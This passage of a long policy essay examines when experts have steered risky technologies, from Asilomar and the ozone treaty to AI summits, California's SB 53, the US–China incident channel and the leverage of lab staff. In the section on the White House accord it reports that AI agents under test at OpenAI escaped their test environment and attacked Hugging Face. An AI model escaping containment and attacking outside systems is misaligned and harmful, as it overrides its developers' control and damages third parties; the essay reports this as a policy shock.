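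In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume genetic engineering experiments that scientists had paused. They recommended precautions based on the estimated danger of each type of experiment. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, turned the recommendations into binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience and found no sign of harm.

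The scientists changed the timing and safety of recombinant DNA research, and probably also who regulated it. Several members of Congress proposed laws on it in 1977, but none passed, partly because the NIH guidelines were already in force. Biologists may have accepted mild rules to avoid harsher ones from politicians. A lawyer at Asilomar had also warned them that they could face lawsuits if anything went wrong. They gave up little, since the full moratorium lasted about seven months and hardly any company had a product at stake.

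Everyone had followed the rules on genetic engineering when scientists were competing to publish, but the rules came under strain within two years of there being money to make. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, was founded in 1976, and several groups were racing to produce insulin in bacteria. In 1977, one of those groups, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results once they realised it was uncertified.

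Asilomar had no effect on military research. Its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then setting up a huge secret biological weapons programme, in violation of a treaty it had signed in 1972. Its scientists went on to engineer antibiotic-resistant bacteria, the sort of experiment Berg's letter had asked people to avoid.

### The ozone negotiations

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere, break apart and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but production for other uses continued to grow.

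Scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Haas thinks shocks like this make governments turn to experts. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had established what was causing the ozone loss. The treaty set up regular scientific reviews and let members tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. By 1992, they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996.

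Every country has since joined the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, and scientists expect it to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040. Ozone policy is the clearest case of steering by all three tests: the experts made a difference, it was in the direction they intended, and it lasted.

The structure of the industry made it much easier to limit CFCs. A few companies produced nearly all of them. The largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply, but CFCs were only about 2% of its sales, and it had a good chance of leading the market for substitutes. By 1986, American producers accepted international limits, which they preferred to American rules that would not bind their foreign competitors.

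However, DuPont had opposed regulation for most of the preceding decade, and no company had a reason to replace CFCs until scientists showed that the chemicals were dangerous. The companies' interests therefore better explain why the change was quick and cheap than why it happened. Haas adds that atmospheric scientists who worked for companies stuck to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with their employer's immediate interests, as he would expect of members of an epistemic community.

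### Gene-edited children

In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines prohibited this, and the organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans but did not report them publicly.

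The consensus was a little less firm than it looked. In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that editing embryos might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions, and He Jiankui claimed to have followed similar principles. But he could have gone ahead without the committee's conclusion, because the equipment was cheap, hundreds of laboratories had the skills, and no editor or funder had to approve the work.

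Nearly perfect compliance isn't enough when laboratories, like AI developers, can each act alone. If each of 300 laboratories independently has a 1% chance of ignoring the consensus, there is a 95% chance that at least one will.

Experts did better at limiting the damage. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China made such work a crime. A third edited child was born in 2019 from the same project, but there was no rush to copy it. Responding after a violation works if each violation does limited harm, but it would be much less useful against the release of a dangerous virus or an open-weight AI model.

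### Conditions that favour expert influence

| Case | Who had to cooperate | Commercial stakes | Military stakes | What experts changed | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Two leading laboratories and several others | Possible nuclear power | Very high | Almost nothing | – |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | A few American journal editors | Small | Very high | Kept key results from Germany | War made secrecy acceptable |
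| Einstein–Szilard letter, 1939 | One president | Small | Very high | Started a small programme slightly earlier | British findings in 1941 mattered more |
| Arms control, 1958–72 | Two governments | Weapons contracts | Very high | Form of the ABM Treaty | Both sides wanted savings and parity |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Researchers in one new field | Small at first | High, but off the agenda | Timing and safety of experiments | Scientists wanted to avoid legislation |
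| Ozone, 1974–92 | A few producers and most governments | Moderate, with substitutes | Low | An industry replaced its product | Producers could profit from substitutes |
| Gene-edited children, 2018 | Hundreds of laboratories | Small | None | Punishment, but not prevention | – |

A small number of actors helps but is not enough, as the failure in 1939 shows. Not everyone has to be willing from the start, either. Nearly two hundred countries eventually gave up CFCs because a few companies made them and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The experts did best when a few people controlled something that everyone else needed, such as journal pages, research grants or a chemical.

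In every success, the people who had to accept restraint also gave up little. The physicists of 1940 kept credit for their discoveries, the biologists could resume work within months, and DuPont had something else to sell. The superpowers gave up defences that might not have worked. None of the cases shows experts persuading people to abandon a very profitable or militarily decisive technology that had no substitute.

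It also helped when countries could check whether others were keeping to the limits. The United States could count Soviet missile sites by satellite, and scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. By contrast, nobody was checking Soviet weapons laboratories for engineered bacteria.

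These findings fit *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which attributes the success of arms control to its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value relative to its perceived horror or destabilising effects. Experts can influence desirability by explaining what a weapon would do, as the strategists did with missile defence, and can make an agreement more feasible by inventing ways to verify it.

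Official positions also mattered. Breit, who held one, achieved in weeks what Szilard had been attempting for over a year. But a position doesn't guarantee influence over the outcome. In 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, Truman ordered the work to go ahead because he feared that the Soviet Union would build the bomb first.

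### How famous cases mislead

Discussions of expert influence mention the hydrogen bomb less often than Asilomar or Montreal. This distorts comparisons like this one, because people remember dramatic successes and forget most failures. Suppose scientists tried to influence a technology 100 times and succeeded in ten. If historians wrote about eight of the successes and nine of the failures, a reader would see a success rate of 47% instead of 10%.

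Szilard's case entered the debate about AI because people cited him as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology and successfully reduced its risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned Katja Grace's study of him to check whether this was true, and introduced the study in *New report* (2015).

Academic research has a similar bias. Twenty years after Haas's article, Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most studies looked narrowly at groups of scientists and single cases. Less famous cases are often less encouraging. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines American and Russian nuclear cooperation programmes in the 1990s, which a network of scientists and strategists supported. Many eventually faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

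The selection of cases can distort the apparent conditions for success as well as the success rate. If historians had forgotten the failure of 1939, we might easily conclude that a handful of laboratories can always reach an agreement. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because nobody writes about a dangerous project that a scientist quietly talked a colleague out of. A better study would start from a complete list of attempts and compare the successes with the failures. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* partly does this in a long appendix of historical attempts at arms control, though experts did not lead all of them. The conditions in the previous section are therefore plausible lessons from seven episodes, and the share of successes among them is not a measure of experts' usual chances.

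### What nuclear history can teach about AI

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. Norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them, and organised communities of experts ("epistemic communities") can start arms control. The third lesson is a warning about accidents. Maas adds that nuclear weapons and military AI differ in key ways.

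Some of these differences make the experts' task harder. Nuclear weapons belong to governments, need scarce materials and have few other uses. By contrast, companies own the most advanced AI models, anyone can copy the weights if they leak, and the same model can write a school's timetable or search for flaws in a power company's software. AI experts also have to convince companies that expect to make a lot of money, while the strategists of the 1960s mainly had to convince two governments that already feared each other's weapons.

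Advanced chips look more like CFCs, because a few companies make them and almost every large developer needs them. But DuPont could sell its customers a substitute, while a chipmaker that refuses an order loses the sale. This is a reason to expect more resistance from the chip industry than the ozone negotiators faced, unless governments' restrictions apply to only a few buyers.

Maas's warning draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly. He expects many military uses of AI to be prone to such failures, and therefore thinks promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. A person supervising such a system may not understand what is happening until it is too late to intervene. Even if experts persuaded every government to require human control of AI weapons, much of the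 danger could remain.

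## AI experts as advisers to governments

None of these historical cases had a control group, so nobody knows for certain what governments would have done without the scientists. Researchers can test scientists' influence more directly when many governments face the same decision and only some hear the evidence.

### Whether research changes officials' decisions

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran such a test with 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention in the capital. They picked 881 at random and invited them to a 45-minute talk about sending reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter described several studies in which such letters had led more people to pay, and gave the mayors a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their towns were sending the letters. In the control group, 32% were,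 and attending the talk raised the chance by ten percentage points.

Only 38% of the invited mayors came, though. If an invitation had no effect on those who stayed away, the invitations changed policy in about 33 of the 881 towns, or just under 4%.

In a companion experiment, 764 officials could exchange lottery tickets, with a trip to the United States as the prize, for the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Learning the result generally moved their estimates towards the study's finding, and larger studies moved them further, but about a quarter of officials didn't change their estimates.

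So officials do listen to research, at least when acting on it is easy. Reminder letters are cheap, mayors can order them without asking a legislature, and no industry loses money from them. Strict rules for AI developers would be expensive and face organised opposition, and nobody can run a randomised trial on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Hjort and colleagues left open whether information would also change more expensive policies, and whether a recommendation without the evidence would have worked as well. A ten-point increase is probably close to the best an AI adviser could hope for from one meeting. But an AI adviser doesn't need 33 successes, because one law in Washington would bind more than half of the frontier developers.

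### Who advises governments about AI

Many of the people who warn governments about catastrophic risks from AI belong to one network, the AI safety community. It grew from the early 2000s out of groups interested in effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible), longtermism (giving great weight to the distant future) and threats to human survival. The community is held together by online forums and career advice that recruit members, forecasts of when dangerous systems will arrive, technical papers on safety, and prize competitions that attract newcomers to problems members consider important. A student who joins through a forum may later work for a laboratory or a ministry, so the community's influence spreads through its members' jobs as well as their arguments.

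Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual community, these researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. If a forecaster, a think tank and a laboratory all take an estimate from the same forum, an official who hears it from each of them may think that three independent sources agree.

In his thesis *Existential Risk* (2025), Kalish asked why the community of AI experts had not gained lasting influence in the United States or China between 2015 and 2024. He found that it had many of the attributes of an epistemic community, in Peter Haas's sense, but that competition between the great powers limited its effect. President Biden's administration was receptive until political divisions and pressure for deregulation grew. China's government supported principles of AI ethics and gave experts official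 roles, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

The explanation is plausible but hard to test by comparing two great powers. The reversal in the United States also coincided with an election, and a new president might have dropped his predecessor's policy even if China had no AI companies. A better comparison would include a country that isn't competing for supremacy, such as Britain.

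Companies also advise governments, and they have more money than safety researchers and know more about their own models. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) studies how companies use these advantages in the United States. It defines regulatory capture as policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest, so lobbying that produces a good law isn't capture.

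Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss and which measurements they use. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the influence of companies on academic research, and nine companies' control over information. These counts don't measure how well each channel works, and people from industry might have given different answers. But companies do put pressure on government. The paper cites a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them.

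A developer's control over information affects even advisers who take no money from companies. If the developer decides which tests outsiders may run, an independent professor's advice to a minister depends on what the developer chose to reveal. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own technical expertise and that academics get computing power and funding from outside industry.

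### Fellowships and think tanks in Washington

Philanthropists have tried to supply some of that expertise. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, trains people with technical knowledge and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington.

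Critics in that article said the network drew lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. They also suspected the licensing rules some of these experts favoured would protect the leading companies from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Karnofsky, who was then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, is married to Anthropic's president.

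Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that the foundation doesn't choose or place the fellows. Defenders can also point out that the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a similar program, sending scientists to work in Congress, since 1973. Congress has had fewer technical advisers of its own since it closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Without outside funding for fellows, a senator's staff might get most of their explanations of AI from lobbyists.

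Both accounts could be right, because a fellow who never promotes a policy may still choose which experts a senator meets. That is a form of agenda-setting, which the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about mostly when companies did it.

The chip export controls of October 2022 are the strongest evidence that people from this network changed policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Its researchers published detailed studies of the chip supply chain and recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. Two of them, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, then joined the National Security Council and were working on technology policy there when the US government introduced the controls. The government would probably have done something similar without them, since it had already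 pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. But the experts may well have brought the controls forward and made them more precise.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of its safety tests. RAND, which also received grants from Open Philanthropy, had supplied early recommendations for the order. Pavel and colleagues, who doubted that governments could control the spread of AI, worked at RAND too, so the funding evidently didn't lead everyone to the same opinion. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

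The comparison supports Kalish's argument. The new president kept the advice that helped the United States compete with China but dropped the advice to ask American companies to accept oversight. But California's legislators later used the order's threshold in Senate Bill 53.

### What the summits achieved

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That month, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two weeks later announced a summit on AI safety. He chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower AI race, to lead a new government team with £100 million to spend.

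That November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park acknowledging that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Hogarth's team became the world's first AI safety institute.

Sunak acted partly because he wanted Britain to look like a leader in technology. But he probably wouldn't have chosen catastrophic risk as the subject, rather than investment or jobs, if experts hadn't been warning about it. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

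The tone changed at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the final declaration, according to Stanford HAI's timeline of the year's AI policy. Britain's government complained that the declaration didn't address national security enough, so its refusal wasn't simply a rejection of safety.

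The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was much larger. Delegates came from over 100 countries, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, and the hosts wanted to discuss "demonstrable impact" in areas such as health care and farming. Mint's opinion article *With China and the US locked in an AI race* traces the shift through the summits' titles, which dropped "Safety" after the first summit, then used "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. It calls the final declaration empty because dozens of countries could sign it without changing anything they did.

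The declarations may be the least important result of the summits. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) counts the international network of institutes that test AI models among the summits' most tangible achievements. The network has removed "safety" from its name, but its members still test models.

Britain's institute passes all three tests of steering fairly well. It probably wouldn't exist without the experts' warnings, it does what they wanted, and it has survived a change of government. Its budget is almost $90 million, compared with $15 million for its American counterpart, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The difference also supports Kalish's argument, since Britain has little chance of dominating AI and therefore less reason to fear that testing will make it lose the lead. The institute can show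 what a model is capable of, but it can't order an American company to withdraw one.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which also came out of the first summit, has had a less visible effect. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and Yoshua Bengio's office released it shortly before the New Delhi summit so that delegates could use its findings (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The governments that received the ozone treaty's scientific reviews had already agreed to limits they could tighten, but the governments reading Bengio's report have no equivalent treaty.

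Bengio also co-chairs a scientific panel at the United Nations with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its 40 members published their first assessment in July 2026. They found that dozens of measures to govern AI already exist but that few people check whether they work, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. One computer scientist therefore leads both of the main international assessments, which shows that a small group can influence what governments read about AI.

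Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI have to decide what counts as a risk or a benefit. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that these are political questions, although the panel's mandate is strictly scientific. McNeil also notes that the panel warns about the power of a few companies while recommending a rapid spread of AI that would need those companies' investment.

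### How experts influenced state laws

Experts have had more success with American states, although their first attempt failed. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, sponsored a California bill called SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire independent auditors. Many technology companies and some prominent AI researchers opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

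Newsom then asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to study what California should do instead. In their final report in June 2025, they favoured transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which contains all three. The report made it easier for him to accept a law on catastrophic risk a year after he had rejected one.

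SB 53 modestly influences developers by making voluntary plans compulsory. The sponsors of SB 1047 had wanted much more, including audits and a shutdown requirement, but the companies that fought them kept both out of law.

Those ideas reappeared in policy proposals. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November 2026 that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, which would set a national minimum for AI rules and also covers the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more capable successors without human help.

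In the same article, Hashim and colleagues criticise people in the AI safety community who have given up on policy because they expect disaster soon, calling this defeatist and premature. Whether they are right depends partly on how quickly laws can pass compared with how quickly AI advances. California took about 19 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of its successor, SB 53, and about nine months for SB 53 alone. A bill proposed in November 2026 would become law in August 2027 on the faster schedule and in mid-2028 on the slower one. Some people think self-improving AI could arrive by the summer of 2027, in which case even the faster schedule might be too slow. If it takes until 2030, legislators have time for a second attempt if the first fails.

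### The White House accord and the US–China incident channel

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Haas would expect such a shock to make governments look for advice, and experts were ready to give it. In September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon endorsed it, while the heads of Meta and Nvidia resisted, according to *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* in The Brussels Times.

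Neither government agreed to slow down. Trump posted that he wanted AI "exactly where it is", and Xi Jinping repeated that AI should always remain under human control. But at their summit in Washington that month, the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. A few days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the companies promised to find and correct safety problems.

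Both measures have the same gap, because no American federal law requires a developer to tell the government about a safety incident or a dangerous capability. Bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. Delo points out that the accord doesn't fill this gap either, because it contains no duty to notify regulators and no deadlines. As a result, the two governments connected by the channel may not know what has happened at companies in their own countries.

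China's government has more power over companies, but several agencies share it, and some of them lack technical knowledge. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or internal logs. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Any resulting rules would be a larger change than anything in the American accord.

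The two governments planned a second round of their AI dialogue for November, and Delo urged them to use that round to make the channel work. A useful first step would be to agree on what counts as an incident. For example, a government might report a model that attacked a foreign hospital but not one that tried and failed, even though a report of the failed attack could help the other government find a weakness in its own models.

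It is hard to credit experts with much of this. They wanted AI development to slow down, but got only a line of communication and a promise, and the Hugging Face attack might have led to both without Amodei's essay. But a line of communication is much easier to extend than to create, and the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow also looked like a small achievement in 1963.

### Declarations without legal force

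The AI100 panel harshly criticised this record in its November 2026 report. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, which relays an article from the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri, the panel said that international talks on AI safety have made no progress. It said that the declarations have no legal force and don't establish norms, and that governments now talk more about economic benefits than about safety. It also said that the United States and China each treat AI as a contest they have to win, although no rules can work unless the two cooperate. Smith lists a similar finding among the report's main conclusions, that governments increasingly discuss AI governance in terms of national security.

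Foreign policy specialists are also pessimistic. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 of them about the state of the world in 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that they disagreed about most things, but almost all thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI.

The panel's judgement is right about binding international rules but too harsh on the period as a whole. The summits helped to create institutes that still test models, and companies' promises prepared the way for California's law. National and state governments set up those institutes and passed that law, and they can legislate without waiting for each other.

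Support for international AI rules is strongest among countries with little of the world's AI computing power. In September, Linford (2026) reported in *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* that 20 countries and the European Union had asked the UN for a watchdog with the power to check compliance. The United States and China were not among them. The UN panel found that those two countries have 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, so the countries asking for inspections have at most 10%.

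The long effort to restrict autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, failed again in November. Governments have discussed these weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014, and thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on the most independent ones in a 2015 open letter. Experts helped make autonomous weapons a subject of diplomacy, but governments still haven't agreed on binding rules. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty, and the countries with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from one.

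Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only in a crisis, when governments can no longer ignore the consequences of inaction. The discovery of the ozone hole had roughly this effect in 1985. Governments then had a draft solution and an industry that could supply substitutes for the chemicals responsible, so experts who expect an AI crisis should prepare their proposals before it comes. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that a moderate shock isn't enough. A crisis could also push governments away from agreement if they blamed one another for it.

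### Whether warnings make governments race

More worryingly, experts might change what governments believe and make things worse by doing so. An adviser who wants a president to take AI seriously has to explain how powerful it could be, and the president may then conclude that the country must have it first. Szilard's warning about a German bomb led to an American programme, and warnings about AI could have the same effect.

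Katja Grace's game between two developers shows how this works. Call the amount that a sole builder takes from the other player *G*, and the amount each loses if AI destroys everything *D*. Building costs one unit. If the rival waits, a player does better by building unless the probability of destruction is above

(*G* − 1)/(*G* + *D*)

| What a sole builder takes (*G*) | Loss if AI destroys everything (*D*) | Builds unless the risk is above |
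|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 10 | 63% |
| 10 | 100 | 8% |
| 20 | 100 | 16% |

Suppose a government thinks it has 100 units to lose and that building transformative AI carries a 10% risk of losing them. If its rival waits and the prize for building is worth 10 units, it will wait too. If an expert convinces it that the prize is worth 20, it will build even if its rival waits. Warnings about AI's danger therefore discourage building, while descriptions of its power encourage it, and experts usually present the two together.

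Officials who come to believe that AI will be powerful may decide to race rather than slow down, and there are signs of this in Washington. In November 2024, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, which warns that a race could end in catastrophe. When his interviewer asked about a pause, he worried that China would not pause and that Americans would end up under the control of Chinese AI. The scenario seems to have convinced him that AI would be powerful, but not that restraint was safe.

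The main reply is that governments would have noticed AI anyway. China's government adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, when few politicians had heard of the AI safety community. ChatGPT then showed hundreds of millions of people what the technology could do, and companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, so a warning from experts adds little to governments' interest. Staying silent would also have had a drawback, because a government that knows nothing about the dangers has no reason to fund a safety institute or pass a law like SB 53.

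This reply is stronger for today's governments than for those of ten years ago. It doesn't justify telling a government that it has to win an AI race, because an expert can warn about AI without saying that. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, who now directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge. She calls the idea of an arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. Leaders who believe in it will refuse to slow down or help anyone else, even though nobody can say where the finish line is.

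Amodei's essay shows how easily the two messages get mixed. He called for both pacing AI development and tightening export controls, so that democracies would keep as large a lead as possible. The Brussels Times notes that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race with the United States ahead. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. It might have done so whatever he wrote, but officials in Beijing had little reason to trust advice about restraint from an American executive who also wanted to deny their companies chips.

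The evidence suggests that experts' warnings have probably added to the AI race, but only a little compared with commercial success and existing rivalry. They are likely to add most when experts describe an enormous prize and a hostile rival, because both raise the value of building first. The effect should be smaller when experts describe dangers that would hurt a country whoever built the system, and when they offer a way to check what the rival is doing.

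Harding recommends the space race as a better model for AI than the arms race. In 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit, while both were still spending heavily to reach the Moon first. Neither gave up much, since missiles on the ground worked better, but they agreed on a limit without first ending the race.

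## AI researchers and executives as decision-makers

AI researchers and executives can change the technology directly, while advisers must persuade governments that can ignore them. Companies cannot train frontier models without people who know how to do it. How much these researchers and executives can change depends on what they control and who would replace them if they refused to cooperate.

### What the builders control

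Few people have trained a frontier model, and companies compete fiercely for them. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Managers who pay that much for researchers have to care what they think. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes using this leverage to influence Anthropic's rivals by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he claims, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think will please the company, which gives rivals a false impression of what researchers value.

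Employees can also refuse work, though this achieves less if another company will accept it. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones. Google let the contract lapse, and other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, while OpenAI and Google reportedly negotiated to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist the military's pressure.

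Staff have far more power when nearly all of them act together. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he had his job back within five days. Some of the directors who dismissed him were deeply worried about AI risk, while many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Employees can evidently use their power to oppose cautious people as well as to support them.

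AI researchers and executives also learn about problems long before outsiders do, and can draw attention to them by resigning. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this put most of his family's wealth at risk. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them.

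Speaking up is harder for employees who want to stay at their company. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, and OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. But the three also warned that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, which could be true whichever side is right.

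Executives have the most direct control. They decide which models to train, how many chips the safety teams get and when a model goes on sale, and they can change these decisions within days. Their main constraints are boards, investors and other companies.

### How replaceable one person or company is

Suppose a researcher does a share *w* of a company's work on its next model. She resigns, her job stays empty for *t* months, and the person who then takes it is *k* times as productive as she was. Over the first year, the company loses this share of its progress:

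*w* × [*t*/12 + (1 − *t*/12)(1 − *k*)]

If a person who does 1% of an AI company's work leaves, her job stays empty for three months and her replacement is 90% as productive, the company loses about 0.3% of a year's progress, or just over a day. If thirty such people leave together, the company will struggle to replace them. If their jobs stay empty for nine months and their replacements are 70% as productive, it loses about 25% of a year's progress, or three months. In this example, thirty people leaving together have about 76 times the effect of one. The effect on the whole field is smaller if they all join a rival.

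The formula only measures a researcher's effect on speed, but her judgement may be harder to replace. Suppose only two in ten qualified people would insist on investigating a strange test result before release. If she is one of them, the investigation will happen, but with a randomly chosen replacement the chance would be 20%. By staying, she raises the chance by 80 percentage points, even though her resignation would delay the model by only a day. This is the best argument for people worried about AI to work at AI companies, but it assumes that managers will listen to them.

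The Alder and Birch example suggests that when a whole company pauses, it delays a new capability only until its nearest rival has it, so a company that is already behind causes no delay. Even if the leader closed down, the delay would be about as long as its lead, and its rivals could hire its researchers and rent its chips. An account from Fudan University describes a report that similarly concludes that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. The report called for a synchronised pause by well-funded laboratories in several countries, with effective verification.

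### Companies founded by people who worried about AI

Some people who worried about AI concluded that the best way to influence it was to build it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, partly because Musk and Altman didn't want Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to control the technology. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company more focused on safety.

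Amodei expected such a company to improve the whole industry through what he calls a "race to the top". Rivals could adopt the safety techniques it published, and they would have to match its practices to attract the best staff. The public would also learn more about the risks.

There is some evidence that one AI company's policies can influence its competitors. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic may not have been the only influence, though, because outside researchers had helped develop the idea and the British government asked companies for such policies before its 2023 summit.

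ChatGPT is the best evidence that these founders sped up the race. Anthropic had finished a first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Google had invented the design behind modern language models and had an unreleased chatbot, so similar products would have appeared without OpenAI, but probably later. A safety technique also contributed to the race. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed how to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. The method later made language models more helpful and less offensive, which made them much easier to sell.

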